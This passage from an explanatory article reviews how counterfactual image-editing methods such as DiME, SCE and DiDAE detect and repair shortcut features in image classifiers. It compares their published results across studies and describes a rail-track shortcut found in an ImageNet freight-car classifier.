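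The strength of the correlation may also matter. In their other 2025 experiments, Bender and colleagues used a Camelyon17 training set with a correlation of 0.96 instead of a perfect one, and SCE raised group accuracy from 55.3% to 78.7%, closing 52% of the gap to 100%.

### DiME's changing results on Square

In October 2026, Bender and colleagues repeated the comparison and got very different results on Square. The table compares them with three earlier sets of results from the same group. The gains in the second column are calculated from the published accuracies.

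| Method | 2025 benchmark | 2025 repair study | January 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 9.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 69.1% |
| ACE | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 38.8% |
| FastDiME | −3.3% | 75.7% | 8.8% | 66.3% |
| SCE | 93.4% | 88.8% | 88.8% | 90.6% |

DiME's jump in gain is unlikely to be due to chance, because the standard deviation of its gain over four runs in October was only 3.5 percentage points. The switch to a classifier trained from scratch on more strongly biased data does not fully explain the jump either, because Bender and Morik had already made that switch in January, with the same formula for gain, and DiME's gain was zero.

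DiME's edits do not seem to have improved much. An edit flipped both the classifier and its distilled copy on about 9% of images in the 2025 benchmark, 6% in January and 8% in October. The cause therefore probably lies in how the program selected the edits or retrained the classifier. In October, the program made two attempts per image, discarded edits that failed to flip the label or looked unlike the dataset, and allowed 800 edits for training and 200 for validation. The published settings do not show which step made the difference.

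Bender and colleagues note that a few reasonable edits may be enough to repair a classifier on simple data. ACE's results fit this idea. Its gain averaged 38.8% over four runs with a standard deviation of 38.8 points, as would happen if two runs failed completely and two gained about 78%. On the much more complex Camelyon17, all four methods' gains in October were within about one point of those in the 2025 benchmark.

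DiME's result on Square casts doubt on the October paper's argument that a classifier learns nothing from a meaningless edit. Training on images with faint added patterns and their original labels resembles adversarial training, which can change the features a network uses. DiME's edits may also have changed the background too little to flip the distilled copy's prediction but enough to weaken the shortcut during retraining. Retraining only on the edits that failed to flip the copy's prediction would test whether such images can repair a classifier.

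SCE's ablation in the 2025 benchmark also suggests that an image can be useful for training without being a faithful explanation. Without inpainting and the L1 penalty, SCE's images were much less likely to reveal the background shortcut on Square, but retraining on them still removed 68.7% of the errors. Removing the lock made the two edits for each image nearly identical, but the gain fell only from 93.4% to 89.9%.

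SCE had the highest gain on Square in October, but not on real photographs. For the blond-hair classifier that relied on gender, DiDAE, which edits along feature directions, had a gain of 35.5%, compared with 23.4% for SCE and 16.0% for DiME. On Camelyon17, DiDAE's average gain was 35.0%, but it varied by ten points between runs.

### A rail-track shortcut in ImageNet

Most of these experiments test whether a method can find and remove a shortcut that the researchers planted or strengthened. Bender and colleagues also looked for an unknown shortcut in a classifier they had trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs to tell freight cars from passenger cars. DiDAE ranked thousands of feature directions by how many checked edits along each one changed the classifier's prediction.

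The top direction changed the body of the railway car, which is a legitimate reason to change the label. The next two changed rail tracks and graffiti. Earlier research had reported graffiti as a spurious feature of freight cars, but the tracks were a new finding. The edited images showed that the classifier responded to a central view down a receding track, rather than to rails in any position, and that it labelled even an empty track "freight car".

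The paper's first author acted as the teacher and marked this direction as spurious. One round of retraining raised group accuracy from 96.4% to 97.2%. The groups are cars with tracks and cars without them.

This is weak evidence of a successful repair because the classifier made few mistakes to begin with. Among images with tracks, it had misclassified only 1 of 28 freight cars and 1 of 17 passenger cars. Correcting that one freight car would raise the group accuracy by 0.9 points, slightly more than the whole improvement. The 40 checked flips are better evidence that the classifier responds to tracks, although many of the edits redrew the entire scene instead of just adding rails.

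The result was clearer for the water-jet shortcut planted in the fireboat classifier. After one round of retraining, accuracy rose from 93.4% to 98.1% on photographs without a jet, where the shortcut had caused errors, but only from 98.8% to 99.3% on photographs with one.

In both cases, the human teacher judged each direction once, from a set of before-and-after pairs, instead of judging every edit. This makes human feedback practical, but it works only if all the edits along a direction change the same thing. In a separate test on Square, one label per direction worked as well as an oracle that judged each edit, with gains of 80.1% and 79.2% respectively. For blond hair, the gain fell from 32.7% with the oracle to 20.9% with one label per direction, because the directions were less cleanly separated and a single label had to cover both useful and misleading edits.
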